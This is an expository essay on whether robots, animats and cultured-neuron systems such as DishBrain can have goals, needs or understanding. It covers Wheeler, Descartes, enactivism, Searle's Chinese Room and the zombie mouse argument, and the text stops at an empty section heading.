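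The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus goes further and rejects the idea that intelligent behaviour depends on inner representations. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, disagrees, and uses another light-seeking robot to explain why. Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues built it in 1992 to reach a light without bumping into things. Its main visual system, partly inspired by a fly's eye, detects only movement, so the robot is blind when it stands still. When it moves, nearby objects shift across its field of view, and it uses these shifts to make a temporary map of the obstacles. It then uses the map to choose the clear path closest to the direction of the light.

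Suppose the light is 10 degrees to the left, and an obstacle covers everything from 15 degrees left to 2 degrees left. The robot can pass the obstacle on the left by heading 5 degrees away from the light, or on the right by heading 8 degrees away. It therefore heads 15 degrees to the left, or slightly more to allow for its own width. Then it makes a new map for the next move.

The robot represents an obstacle only as a region, in a certain direction from itself, that it has to avoid to reach this light. It doesn't store the shapes or absolute positions of objects. Wheeler calls such states action-oriented representations, adapting a term from the philosopher Andy Clark. He thinks they still have a place once we give up detailed inner models, although some mechanisms, including the cricket's, don't need even these.

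This robot has a better claim to intentionality than the vehicle, because its map can be wrong. If the robot mapped a sharp edge painted on the floor as an obstacle, it would swerve when nothing was in its way. But that is a mistake only because Franceschini's group meant the map to show obstacles.

Wheeler admits that special-purpose mechanisms solve only half of the frame problem. They explain how a creature acts well within one situation, but not how it switches to a new one. He suggests that the other half may be solved by GasNets, artificial neural networks in which simulated gases spread and change how whole groups of neurons behave. Researchers have used artificial evolution to produce GasNets that control robots in simple tasks, and some reorganise themselves as they run. When Wheeler was writing, though, nobody had shown that they could switch between contexts, which often involves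 reconsidering what the task is. The light-seeking vehicle can't do this because it has only one task.

### What Descartes expected of a machine

René Descartes famously said that animals are machines. In *God's Machines*, Wheeler shows that Descartes had a much higher opinion of machines than people often assume when they take him to have meant that animals are crude mechanisms with nothing going on inside.

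Descartes used the word "machine" in more than one sense. In the broadest sense, a machine is any material system that obeys blind physical causes, so everything in the physical universe is one. A clock is a machine in a richer sense, because it can go wrong. A broken clock obeys the laws of physics as much as a working one does, so to explain what is wrong with it we need a standard that it fails to meet. An animal's body can also go wrong, and Descartes thought of it as a collection of parts that each do a special job.

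Descartes thought that such a body could do a great deal without a mind, including storing memories and having "internal movements of the appetites and passions". In his view, when the stomach is empty, activity in its nerves is enough to start the movements of finding food and eating. In humans, this activity often also causes a conscious sensation of hunger, and reason may then stop the movements. Descartes therefore distinguished between looking for food because one's stomach is empty and feeling hungry.

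Whether Descartes thought animals felt anything is less clear. On the standard reading, he held that a bodily machine has no conscious experience. Gordon Baker and Katherine Morris argue that he allowed that machines could "feel pain", in the sense of responding to stimuli in finely differentiated ways. Wheeler doubts that Descartes would have counted this as consciousness, because then the mechanical animals that rich people bought to amuse their guests would have been conscious too. Descartes imagined a machine that cries out that you are hurting it when you touch it in a certain place, but he gave this as an example of what a machine could do, not as a sign that it was in pain.

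Descartes thought that no machine could be flexible enough to reply sensibly to whatever people said to it, or to act appropriately in every situation of life, because it would need a separate part for each. He thought humans could do this because reason is "a universal instrument". He called such a machine *moralement impossible*, which Wheeler takes to mean impossible for all practical purposes. On this reading, Descartes was making a claim about what engineers could build, and further research could prove him wrong. Wheeler thought in 2008 that Descartes's challenge was still essentially unanswered, but the part about conversation looks much weaker today.

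Descartes was also unsure where the standards for how a body should work come from. A person with dropsy, a disease in which fluid collects in the body, has a dry throat but doesn't need a drink. In one place, Descartes says that "disordered" is only a label we attach to this body from outside. But he also says that God made the body, which suggests that it goes wrong when it fails to do what God intended. Wheeler adds that most people today would appeal to natural selection and say that a part of the body is supposed to do whatever it did that helped the animal's ancestors survive and reproduce.

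If somebody cuts one of the light-seeking vehicle's wires, it drives in circles. This is a breakdown because the builder wanted the vehicle to reach the lamp. If the builder had wanted a machine that circles, cutting the wire would be a repair. Similarly, a living cricket that walks past a singing male has made a mistake by a standard that evolution set, but a robot cricket with exactly the same circuit can fail only by Webb's standard. (Animats that get their circuits from simulated evolution, such as Larissa Albantakis's, are harder to classify, because selection shaped them but a programmer decided what to select for.) Two creatures could therefore be alike in every working part, and only one would have a goal of its own. It seems odd that this should depend on the distant past, which makes no difference to what either of them does next.

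### Systems that maintain themselves

The enactive approach avoids this problem by basing goals on how a system is organised now. It also relies less on inner representations. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reconstructing the Cognitive World*, a review of an earlier book by Wheeler, contrasts him on this point with the enactive school of Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela.

The central idea is organisational closure, which a system has when its processes produce and maintain one another. A living cell, for example, has a membrane that holds its chemicals together, and reactions between these chemicals build the membrane. If the reactions stop, the membrane decays, and if the membrane bursts, the reactions stop.

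This is different from a closed loop like the robot cricket's. The light-seeking vehicle also has a closed loop, since its turning affects what it senses, but its motors and wires don't make each other. A factory made both, and they would last just as long if nobody ever switched the vehicle on.

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama use closure to explain what it means for a part to work properly. The heart is supposed to pump blood because the rest of the body depends on it to keep going, and the heart depends on the rest of the body. The standard can be quite precise, since the body needs blood at a certain rate. No designer has to intend this, and we don't need to know the heart's evolutionary history, so even the parts of a self-maintaining cell that a chemist had just assembled from scratch could malfunction.

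On this view, the vehicle has the wrong kind of body. The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke is associated with a distinction between weak and strong embodiment. A weakly embodied system has sensors and motors that connect it with its surroundings, and any hardware that made the same connections would do equally well. In a strongly embodied system, the processes that keep the body alive are part of what gives it a mind. Froese and Ziemke argued in 2009 that robots built only around sensing and moving aren't enough for understanding real agency, and that an agent must also produce and maintain its own identity. Nasuto and Bishop similarly think that understanding requires a connection with the body's internal states, such as its need for food, as well as with the outside world. They later use this view against robots controlled by living neurons.

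In a 2006 passage that Nasuto and Bishop quote, Xabier Barandiaran and Alvaro Moreno questioned why making your own tissue should have anything to do with thinking. They found it more intuitive to link cognition to sensing and moving than to "material self-constructing processes". They also said that requiring self-construction would be awkward for robotics, because no robot that didn't construct itself could have a mind. Nasuto and Bishop reply that this objection is either a matter of convenience or a confusion. The self-construction found in a single cell is only one form of organisational closure, and nervous systems and even societies can have others.

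Nasuto and Bishop are right that a theory isn't false just because it is awkward for roboticists. But Barandiaran and Moreno still thought self-maintenance mattered. In another passage from the same paper, quoted by Barandiaran and Rama, Barandiaran and Moreno say that cognition is distinguished by the preservation of "a web of dynamic sensorimotor structures". They think a mind has to maintain its patterns of behaviour, but not necessarily its own body. Nasuto and Bishop accept that closure can take different forms, so the two sides are closer than they appear.

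A habit is the simplest pattern of this kind. Barandiaran and Rama compare it to a riverbed, which channels the water that carves it deeper. A robot could have a similar habit of taking a certain route, with a strength that falls by a tenth each day and rises by 1 each time the robot takes the route. If it goes once a day, the strength settles at 10. The robot might take the route only while the strength is above 5. If somebody then blocks the route for six days, the strength drops to 5.3, and the habit recovers once the route reopens. After seven days the strength drops to 4.8, and the robot never takes the route again.

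This habit maintains itself and can die out, but that doesn't mean the robot has a stake in it. Barandiaran and Rama agree that one habit isn't enough, and say it is more like a parasite than a subject. They think an agent exists only when many habits depend on each other, so that losing one can threaten the rest. They don't say how many habits it takes, and it's hard to see how anyone could give a number.

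### What happens when it fails

Barandiaran and Rama also discuss a problem with describing a goal as an attractor, as scientists often do. An attractor is a state that a system tends to settle into, like the bottom of the marble's bowl. If a goal were whatever state a system ends up in, no system could ever miss its goal. Death would be the main goal of every living thing, and a vehicle that got stuck behind a sofa would have reached its goal.

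They therefore require more than an end state. The goal must shape the behaviour from the start, so finding a 50-euro note in the street doesn't mean that you went for a walk to find it. The agent must be able to correct for small disturbances and find another way around large obstacles. When it succeeds, it should move on to something else. If it fails, it should adjust its behaviour, try another method, or give up and turn to a different goal that fits its other aims. Their example is somebody at a party who wants ginger ale in a particular glass. The person tries the fridge, the pantry and a shop before finding some in a café, then goes back to look for the glass.

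The vehicle does badly on this test. Nothing triggers its search for the lamp, because its sensors are always connected to its wheels. It does turn back when somebody knocks it off course. But if a low box is in front of the lamp, it just pushes against the box. When it reaches the lamp, it goes on pushing, and if the bulb burns out, it stops where it is. Franceschini's robot does better with the box, because it can choose a way around.

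Genuine goals also make genuine mistakes possible. Barandiaran and Rama's main example is a mistake that babies make between about 8 and 12 months old. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the baby finds it each time. Then the adult hides it in place B while the baby watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the baby reaches for A again. Repeating the A trials makes the error more likely, and babies who stand up for the B trials do much better, which suggests that the error has a lot to do with bodily habits. Reaching for A is an error because the baby is trying to get the toy. If the vehicle drives into a mirror that reflects the lamp, we can call that a mistake too, but it isn't clear that the mistake is the vehicle's own.

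An engineer could program most of this behaviour, for example by making a robot try to reach the lamp three times, take another route, and then give up and go to the window. Barandiaran and Rama expect this objection, and reply that a robot which halts at the end of a task may be indifferent to having completed it. Even a robot that records an attempt as "failed" is indifferent if the record has no further consequences. They say that a real agent that gives up is left with a trace of "frustration, anger, regret, resentment or even relief", which changes its later goals.

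This reply is a problem for them if the traces have to be felt, because then only something with feelings could have goals, and we would need to know whether a robot feels before we could say whether it wants anything. If the traces are only lasting changes in what the agent does next, a robot can have them too. The difference between the baby and the robot must then be the self-maintaining organisation behind the behaviour, and we can't determine whether a robot has that organisation by listing what it does.

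### Is a battery level a need?

Many robots regulate something inside themselves, and the light-seeking vehicle could easily do so too with a battery and a charging plate under the lamp. The battery holds 100 units and loses 2 for every minute of driving. When the charge falls below 30, a switch connects the light sensors to the wheels, and the vehicle has 15 minutes to reach the lamp. The switch disconnects the sensors when the charge reaches 90, and the vehicle then wanders.

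This vehicle behaves much more like an animal. It looks for the lamp when its battery is low, stops when the battery is nearly full, and then does something else. Dennett's robot also had to fetch its power source to keep running, and Wheeler says that it "needs power to survive". Strannegård and colleagues would presumably count the battery level among an animat's needs.

But "need" has two meanings. A car needs petrol in the sense that it won't run without it. A mouse needs food in this sense too, but going without food is also bad for the mouse. The vehicle uses its charge only to move, so if its battery runs flat, you can leave the vehicle on a shelf for a month, recharge it, and it will work as before. A mouse that has had no food for a month is dead, because it needs food to rebuild the body it uses to find more food.

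All three accounts lead to roughly the same conclusion, that this vehicle has no goals of its own. Charging doesn't maintain or replicate its structure, so the vehicle doesn't meet Bogdan's condition. Wheeler can say that its control system works well, but a person set the switch at 30 and decided what would count as working. The vehicle also has no organisational closure, and it needs a charged battery only in the sense that a car needs petrol.

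The case is harder if the vehicle has to learn its routes to the lamp and stores them in a kind of memory that loses its contents when the power fails. Charging then preserves the routes, and the vehicle uses the routes to reach the charger. If the battery runs flat, the vehicle loses something it built up through its own activity and needed to keep running. This is a small case of processes maintaining each other. Anyone who accepts Barandiaran and Moreno's version of self-maintenance should say that the vehicle is starting to have a need of its own. Those who insist on strong embodiment will disagree, because its motors and wheels still come from a factory and don't depend on what it does. An engineer with a backup could also restore the routes, which nobody can do for the mouse.

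In 2019 the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed going much further in this direction by building robots out of soft materials, with bodies that work only within a narrow range of conditions, so that the robots would have their own survival to look after. They pointed out that people usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking whose goals they are. In 2022 Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested part of this idea in software. Their artificial neural network classified images, and classifying an image could change its ability to learn, so its mistakes affected the network itself. It adapted better than an ordinary network when the correct labels kept changing. That is a useful result about learning, but the network had no body to maintain, and the researchers had decided what would help or harm it.

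A soft robot that could really wear out, and had to find what it needed to repair itself, would be a much better candidate for having goals than any light-seeking vehicle. Man and Damasio called their proposal a design for "feeling machines" and suggested that regulating its own body might give a robot something akin to feelings, which it could use to evaluate its actions. But a robot can detect that something is wrong with its body and act to fix it without feeling anything. Descartes thought that the nerves of an empty stomach could similarly prompt a body to act without any feeling.

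## Robots controlled by living neurons

Hybrid animats use living neurons instead of artificial ones. Someone who doubts that metal and silicon could ever want or feel anything may be less sure about a machine that runs on brain cells. But these machines also rely heavily on a computer, so we need to know which parts of their behaviour come from the cells.

### How a hybrid animat works

A team at the University of Reading built one of the best-known examples, described in *Controlling a Mobile Robot with a Biological Brain* (Warwick, Xydas and colleagues, 2010). Nasuto, who was on the team, and Bishop explain that the researchers took cortex from rat foetuses and separated the cells, which destroyed the tissue's structure. The team then spread the cells over a plate with a grid of electrodes in its base, and supplied nutrients, growth hormones and antibiotics.

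Within a day, the neurons grew a dense network of new connections. Within a week they began to fire spontaneously, and over the following weeks this activity grew into bursts that spread across the whole culture. According to The Scientist's *A robot with a real brain*, the culture had 50,000 to 100,000 neurons and 60 electrodes, or roughly a thousand neurons per electrode.

The electrodes can both record from the neurons and stimulate them. One computer picked out features of the recorded activity, and another turned these features into commands for the wheels of a small commercial robot. The robot's ultrasonic sensors measured its distance from the walls of its pen, and software converted the readings into electrical pulses for the culture. The pulses changed how the neurons fired, which changed how the robot moved and therefore the next readings.

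In this closed loop, the neurons connect to each other, fire spontaneously, and respond to a pattern of pulses with a pattern of firing. The software does the rest, including determining which firing counts as "turn left" and which pulses stand for a wall.

A culture of neurons can steer a robot without learning anything. Suppose firing at electrode B reliably follows a pulse at electrode A. A programmer can send a pulse to A whenever a wall is near, and turn the robot whenever B records firing. The robot will then avoid walls, but the culture is only relaying a signal, as a wire would. If the programmer reversed the turn command, the same neurons would drive the robot into the wall. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior*, a simulation study, notes that some earlier animats avoided obstacles or followed objects in this fixed way, without learning.

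### Robots with nothing to learn

DeMarse, Wagenaar and colleagues (2001) described an early hybrid animat in *The Neurally Controlled Animat*. They connected a culture of rat cortical neurons to an animal in a virtual world. The neurons' activity moved the animal, and a computer sent them electrical feedback about what happened to it. The researchers wanted to study how living neural networks process information, but their main achievement was getting this feedback loop to work.

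The group then connected a culture of neurons to a physical robot. In *The Neurally-controlled Artificial Animal*, DeMarse, Wagenaar and Potter (2002) describe a small wheeled robot in a circular pen with eight infrared emitters around the edge. The robot's sensors measured its distance from the emitters, and a computer passed this information to the neurons. MIT Technology Review's *Rat Brained Robot* (2002) called it the first robotic mechanism under the control of cultured neurons and "a thinker, not a fighter", but also described its path as apparently chaotic. Early demonstrations like these had no specific goal, so nothing the robot did could count as a failure, which makes it hard to tell whether the neurons were steering or just producing movement.

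Another early robot used tissue that had kept its natural structure. Mussa-Ivaldi and colleagues connected it to the brainstem of a lamprey, an eel-like fish, and then changed the sensitivity of the robot's sensors on one side. The brainstem tended to compensate for the imbalance, and its behaviour changed over the long term, though nobody had set it a goal or trained it.

Nasuto and Bishop report that the Reading robot avoided obstacles, but its behaviour was still simple, and they compare it to a Braitenberg vehicle. When the university announced the robot in 2008, the team was still "working towards getting the robot to learn", according to SpaceRef's *Robot with a Biological Brain*. *Black boxes revised* says researchers in this field "are not modest about what they have achieved", citing the Reading team's talk of a "biological brain" as an example. The criticism seems fair, since a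 layer of cells that have formed new connections is far simpler than a brain.

### Training a culture to go in one direction

In *Spatio-temporal electrical stimuli shape behavior of an embodied cortical network*, Bakkum, Chao and Potter (2008) describe how they trained a culture of rat cortical neurons to move a simulated animal in a chosen direction.

The software set the animal's direction using the culture's centre of activity, the average position of the electrodes weighted by how much activity each one recorded. In a simplified example, four electrodes sit at the corners of a square, each one unit left or right of the centre and one unit above or below it. The top right electrode records six spikes, the top left two, and the bottom two one each. The horizontal position of the centre of activity is (6 + 1 − 2 − 1)/10 = 0.4, and the vertical position is (6 + 2 − 1 − 1)/10 = 0.6, so the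 animal moves up and to the right. To make it go straight up, the trainers need the culture to respond differently, for example with four spikes at each top electrode.

They used three kinds of stimulation, according to a review by Yaron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction*. Probe pulses produced the responses that moved the animal, training patterns were meant to change those responses, and random background pulses kept the network stable. The software didn't need information about how the neurons were connected. It tried training patterns, measured how the animal's movement changed, and used the results to refine its choice of patterns.

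The culture reached the desired activity within tens of minutes, and later needed fewer training pulses to reach it again. Bakkum (2007) reports in his doctoral thesis, *Dynamics of Embodied Dissociated Cortical Cultures for the Control of Hybrid Biological Robots*, that after two hours of training, the changes in the culture stayed significantly above their normal level for 80 minutes. This is much better evidence of learning than obstacle avoidance, because the neurons themselves changed.

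As a control, he replayed a successful sequence of pulses without letting the culture's behaviour affect it. The sequence didn't produce lasting changes, so the amount of stimulation can't explain the result.

The results have a simpler explanation than that the culture learned from the consequences of its actions, as a rat does when it presses a lever for food. The thesis also reports that the training needed different patterns at different times, presumably because a pattern's effect depends on the state of the network. The software could choose a pattern to suit the culture's current state during the live experiment, but not during the replay. On this explanation, the neurons changed, but only the software kept track of the goal.

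### Pong in a dish

Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, developed DishBrain, a system in which the software follows a fixed rule instead of searching for the right training pattern, and the culture has to adapt. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) published the results in *Neuron* as *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience when embodied in a simulated game-world*.

Researchers grew about 800,000 cortical cells from mouse embryos, or about a million cells derived from human stem cells, on a chip with some 26,000 electrodes. The culture then played a version of Pong, an early video game in which the player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball. Eight electrodes delivered pulses to the culture. Which electrode was active indicated the ball's position relative to the paddle, and the pulse rate rose from 4 to 40 per second as the ball came closer. Every 10 milliseconds, the software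 counted the spikes in two "motor regions" and moved the paddle up or down depending on which was more active. The researchers had chosen these regions in advance, and the cells in them had no special connection with movement.

When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes delivered the same burst of pulses, at 100 per second for a tenth of a second. When the paddle missed, the electrodes delivered stronger pulses at random places and times for four seconds. The game then paused for four seconds and restarted with the ball going in a random direction.

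This feedback drew on the free energy principle, a theory associated with Karl Friston, who co-wrote the paper. The theory implies that living systems act to make their sensations more predictable. If so, neurons should come to avoid activity that leads to random stimulation, and so miss less often.

The main experiment consisted of 399 sessions of 20 minutes each. It had three kinds of control: chips that contained only the nutrient fluid, cultures that moved the paddle without receiving any information about the game, and sessions in which random noise from a computer moved the paddle. The researchers compared the average rally, or number of hits before a miss, in the first five minutes and the last fifteen. Only the mouse and human cultures that received information and feedback improved, and by the end they did better than all three control groups.

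Calculated from the test statistics, the average gain in the human cultures was about 0.9 times the standard deviation of the gains across sessions (10.44/√138). In the mouse cultures it was about 0.6 times (6.15/√101). If the gains followed a bell curve, about four in five human sessions and nearly three in four mouse sessions would have shown some improvement. The effect was substantial, but the cultures still didn't play well, and the researchers classed any rally of more than three hits as "long".

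There are also reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect:

- The 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures, and the 101 mouse sessions from 9. Sessions with the same culture are likely to resemble each other, so there is less independent evidence than the number of sessions suggests.
- The human cultures started out worse than the chips with no cells, so part of their improvement was recovery from a bad start.
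- The researchers didn't assign cultures to conditions at random, and they knew which condition they were testing, although they tried to hide this before the final analysis.
- The cultures didn't reliably remember anything from one session to the next, and seemed to learn the game again each time.

A problem in the pilot studies shows how easily software can make a culture appear skilled. If the system fails to screen out its own pulses when it records from the culture, it can count them as neural activity and move the paddle towards the ball by itself. The researchers suspected that this had contributed to the apparent skill of some controls. They tried one method of screening out the pulses, but it failed, and they replaced it before the main experiment.

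A second experiment tested whether feedback was necessary. One group of cultures received the usual stimulation after hits and misses. For another group, a miss led to silence and then a restart. A third group got no feedback, and after a miss the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle and the game continued. Information about the ball's position wasn't enough for significant improvement over time, which occurred only in the first group, although the group that got silence did better than the group that got no feedback.

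Kagan and colleagues interpret this as support for the free energy principle but call the evidence inconclusive. They also mention a more ordinary possibility, that the regular bursts after a hit strengthen the connections that were just active, while the random pulses after a miss disrupt them. Patterns of activity that lead to hits would then tend to survive, much as successful rules gained strength in Wilson's asterisk. The culture would improve at Pong without predicting the ball's path or wanting to avoid noise.

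### The dispute over "sentience"

The title of the DishBrain paper says that the neurons "exhibit sentience", and its conclusion refers to "intelligent and sentient behavior". The paper defines a system as sentient if it is "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes, but most readers will take these phrases to mean that the neurons felt something.

In 2023 Fuat Balci and colleagues published an objection in *Neuron*, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*. Kagan's group replied in the same journal with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, which treated the dispute as largely about what "sentience" means.

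Scientists can define their terms as they like, and the cultures did respond to stimulation and adapt to it. But this definition is extremely broad. It would also make Wilson's asterisk sentient, because the asterisk responded to the squares around it and changed its rules with experience, yet nobody thinks it can be hurt. The definition appears in the introduction, so people who see only the title won't find it. The abstract doesn't mention sentience, and the experiment would be just as interesting without the word in the title.

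The experiment provides hardly any evidence of sentience, in the sense of a capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. The researchers measured hits, misses and patterns of firing. The strengthening and disruption of connections would explain the result without assuming that the cultures learned to avoid random stimulation because it was unpleasant. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish an unpleasant stimulus from one that merely changes a network.

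The wording has nevertheless affected later discussion. *Playing Brains*, a paper on the ethics of DishBrain, has "silicon sentience" in its subtitle, though the system's neurons aren't silicon. Yaron and colleagues cite Balci's objection in their 2025 review and say that questions about intelligence and sentience remain.

### Newer tasks and neuron-based computers

In 2025, Cortical Labs launched the CL1, a commercial computer that runs on living human neurons. A Swiss company, FinalSpark, rents out remote access to small pieces of lab-grown brain tissue. These products could make it easier for independent laboratories to repeat experiments like DishBrain, which would be more informative than another demonstration by Cortical Labs, which sells the CL1.

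The DishBrain group has also compared its cultures with deep reinforcement learning, in which an artificial neural network learns by trial and error. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* reports the comparison, using data from both mouse and human cells. According to Yaron and colleagues' summary, the neurons learned faster when there was little training data. This could matter for computing, but a comparison using little data favours whichever learner improves first, and the slower learner could still end up the better player.

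Other groups have tried different tasks, and it isn't always clear how much the neurons contribute. In an experiment by Yada and colleagues, a culture helped control a robot that found its way through a maze to a goal. A learning algorithm called FORCE turned the culture's irregular firing into a usable signal, and the culture received an electrical pulse whenever the robot hit an obstacle. Chen and colleagues reported in a preprint that they had trained cultures to play "tit for tat", a strategy of copying the other player's last move. But their stimulation adapted to what the culture did, as Bakkum's had, so we can't tell from the strategy alone how much of it came from the neurons.

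Ash Robbins, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and his colleagues tested mouse brain organoids, which are small three-dimensional pieces of tissue grown from stem cells, on a standard control problem called Cartpole. The player has to keep a pole upright by moving the cart it stands on. The pole falls faster the further it leans, so the player has to correct small errors early. The organoids improved when they received targeted electrical feedback.

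AZoLifeSciences' *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Masters a Classic Computing Benchmark* (2026) quotes the neuroscientist Keith Hengen, who points out that the tissue had "no dopamine, no sensory experience, no body to sustain, no goals to pursue". He concludes that the capacity for adaptive computation is intrinsic to cortical tissue. "Masters" is a strong word here, since Hengen describes tissue that feedback can push towards a solution. If he is right, this kind of learning doesn't require many of the things people associate with wanting and feeling, so it is weak evidence for either.

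### What the living tissue adds

The neurons in a hybrid animat fire, release chemical signals and change their connections, as neurons in an animal do. This means that the animat isn't open to the objection, made by some people, that a robot can't have a mind because it's made of the wrong material. They may believe that experience depends on some chemical or physical property of neurons that a computer can only simulate.

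If experience depends on living neurons, it must also depend on how they are organised and what they are doing. A person under deep general anaesthesia has a brain full of living neurons but, as far as we can tell, may experience nothing. DishBrain has roughly as many cells as a honeybee has neurons, but a bee's neurons form distinct regions with different functions and connect to eyes, antennae, wings and a gut. The neurons in the dish form a single layer, and the researchers chose the "sensory" and "motor" regions by dividing up the chip.

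Nasuto and Bishop are more impressed by the biology of these cultures. The Reading team found patterns of connection like those in the cortex, and neurons that use acetylcholine, a chemical involved in attention, learning and working memory. Nasuto and Bishop infer that cultures could in principle support these abilities if suitably embedded. But they explain that in an intact brain, structures beneath the cortex supply it with acetylcholine, which allows the brain to coordinate changes across the whole cortex. A cortical culture has neurons that release and respond to the chemical, but lacks those structures.

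Yaron and colleagues describe a proposal by Zierenberg and colleagues that bursts of activity spread across cultures because the neurons receive so little input, whereas the cortex of a living animal receives a constant stream of it. A culture's organisation also affects how well it controls a robot. Tessadori and colleagues grew neurons from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, in separate but connected compartments. These cultures steered a virtual robot around obstacles better than randomly connected cultures of the same kind of neurons.

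A culture's activity also does nothing to meet its own needs. Each cell maintains itself, but playing Pong well doesn't help it to survive. The DishBrain researchers replaced half of the nutrient fluid every two days, however well the culture had played. Playing could even be dangerous, since cultures didn't tolerate sessions of more than an hour and a half, probably because the extra heat made their fluid evaporate. Kagan and colleagues accurately call the goal-directed behaviour "externally defined", since a miss is bad only by the rules of the game. Nasuto and Bishop go further and argue that hybrid animats have no understanding at all, and that even a complete, living body wouldn't be enough to give them any.

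## The zombie mouse argument

Nasuto and Bishop's 2013 case against hybrid animats relies on an imaginary mouse. A scientist uses light to control the mouse's brain, making it press levers in a code that spells out sensible answers to questions in Chinese. Nasuto and Bishop expect the mouse to understand neither the questions nor its answers, although it has a living brain in a complete living body. A dish of neurons attached to a robot has much less of a body, so they don't expect it to understand any more than the mouse does.

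### The Chinese Room

The argument extends a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle was responding to people who said that programs like Schank and Abelson's, which answered questions about simple stories, understood the stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant and storms out disappointed. If you ask whether he ate the hamburger, Schank and Abelson's program answers that he didn't, because it contains a "script" of how customers normally behave.

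Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules identify Chinese characters only by their shapes and tell him which ones to hand out in response to those he receives. To the people outside, the writing they send in is a story with some questions, and the characters he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that nobody can distinguish his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories in the ordinary way. The people outside find both sets of answers equally good, but he understands only the English ones.

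A computer running the same rules has nothing that Searle lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either. He argues that running a program, whatever the program is, isn't enough for understanding, because syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) isn't enough for semantics (what the symbols mean). He still accepted that machines can think, since he regarded humans as machines that do.

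Searle anticipated several replies. According to the systems reply, he is only one part of a system, and the whole system of man, rule book and paper understands Chinese. He answered that he could memorise the rule book, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word. According to the brain simulator reply, a program that copied every neuron of a Chinese speaker would understand Chinese. Searle imagined replacing the neurons with water pipes and opening and closing their valves according to the rules, and said that neither he nor the pipes would understand.

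The robot reply is the most relevant to animats. According to this reply, symbols get their meaning from a connection with the world, so the program should control a robot with cameras and motors. Searle answered that the camera's signals would reach him as more symbols. Some of the symbols he handed out would move the robot's arms, but he wouldn't know it.

Nasuto and Bishop agree with Searle and add their own reason. If the people outside the room ask, in Chinese, "Are you hungry?", the rule book may produce a sensible answer, but the answer has no connection with Searle's stomach. If they locked him in, he would starve, because he couldn't tell them in Chinese that he needed food. Nasuto and Bishop think a robot has a similar problem however many sensors it has, because its symbols track the outside world but nothing in the robot needs anything.

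An engineer could connect a gauge to Searle's stomach and add its readings to the symbols he receives. Searle would then ask for food at the right times and survive, without knowing what he had asked for. So the starvation example shows that the original rule book lacks some information, but adding it wouldn't give Searle any understanding. Nasuto and Bishop need to argue instead that hunger matters to a living body in a way that a number on a gauge doesn't.

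### Why a mouse?

Hybrid animats seem to avoid this problem because their neurons are alive. Nasuto and Bishop sort hybrids of tissue and machine by asking "who is in charge". A person with a cochlear implant understands what she hears, but she already had the capacity to understand, so the implant doesn't show that machinery can understand. They say a formal system is in charge of existing animats. If such an animat understood something, that would be a real challenge to Searle.

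They have two reasons for thinking it wouldn't. The first is that it lacks a body, and here they rely on an argument by Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson about a brain in a vat. In this thought experiment, surgeons remove your brain and keep it alive in a tank, where a supercomputer gives it exactly the electrical signals it would normally receive. Many people assume your experience would carry on as before. Cosmelli and Thompson argue that it would do so only if the vat and computer served as a substitute body. The brain would have to control this body, which would have to regulate its own internal processes and interact with the outside world. They conclude that consciousness depends on the brain and body keeping each other going, not on the brain alone.

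The equipment that keeps a culture of neurons alive is much more like a vat than a body. The Reading robot's wheels and sensors, for example, have nothing to do with feeding the cells. But Cosmelli and Thompson were writing about consciousness. *Zombie mouse in a Chinese room*, a 2015 version of the argument by Nasuto, Bishop and colleagues, says only that the same reasoning "might as well apply to intentionality". It might, but a condition for being conscious isn't automatically a condition for understanding.

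Their second reason is that an animat's trainers impose its behaviour from outside, in a way that is arbitrary with respect to the cells' biology. The mouse separates this reason from the first because it has everything that Cosmelli and Thompson ask for. If it still fails to understand, a missing body can't be the explanation.

### Steering a rat

Nasuto and Bishop based their zombie mouse on real experiments. In the earliest, Sanjiv Talwar, John Chapin and their colleagues in New York steered rats by remote control. *Rat navigation guided by remote control* (Talwar, Xu and Hawley, 2002) describes this as a way of training animals by stimulating key areas of their brains, without the usual sounds and food.

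Science News' *Rescue Rat* reports that the team fitted five rats with electrodes and backpacks of electronics. The team placed one electrode in the medial forebrain bundle, a pathway involved in reward, and others in the areas that process signals from the left and right whiskers. They stimulated a whisker area to cue a turn, then stimulated the reward pathway if the rat turned the right way. A later paper by another group, *Automatic Training of Rat Cyborgs for Navigation*, says that the cue feels to the rat as if its whiskers were touching a barrier on one side. That group's cues were trains of 10 to 15 pulses, ten milliseconds apart, so each lasted little more than a tenth of a second.

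The rats first learned the cues in a tight figure-eight course, according to Scientific American's *Researchers Guide Rats by Remote Control*. The team could then guide them through piles of concrete rubble and across brightly lit open spaces, which rats normally avoid. Genome Biology (2002) reports that the operator could be up to 500 metres away, and that pulses to the reward pathway also drove the rats forward.

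The rats still made choices, however. innovations-report's *Here come the Ratbots* reports that after a week the rats had learned to turn on cue without a reward, but that even continuous stimulation of the reward pathway couldn't make one jump from a dangerous height. Talwar said, "They're not zombies, they work with their instincts." According to *A Novel Method for the Locomotion Control of a Rat Robot*, rats in this kind of system need one to two weeks to learn the steering cues, and retraining every few days to keep responding well.

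Nasuto and Bishop recognise in their 2013 paper that these rats are therefore unsuitable for their purpose. The training works only because the rat wants the reward and can tell the cues apart. A rat trained this way to manipulate symbols might attach its own meanings to them, such as "turn here for something nice". Any understanding would come from the rat's own mind, as it does with the cochlear implant. Electrodes are also too crude to produce complicated patterns of activity, because they stimulate whatever cells are near them.

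### Controlling neurons with light

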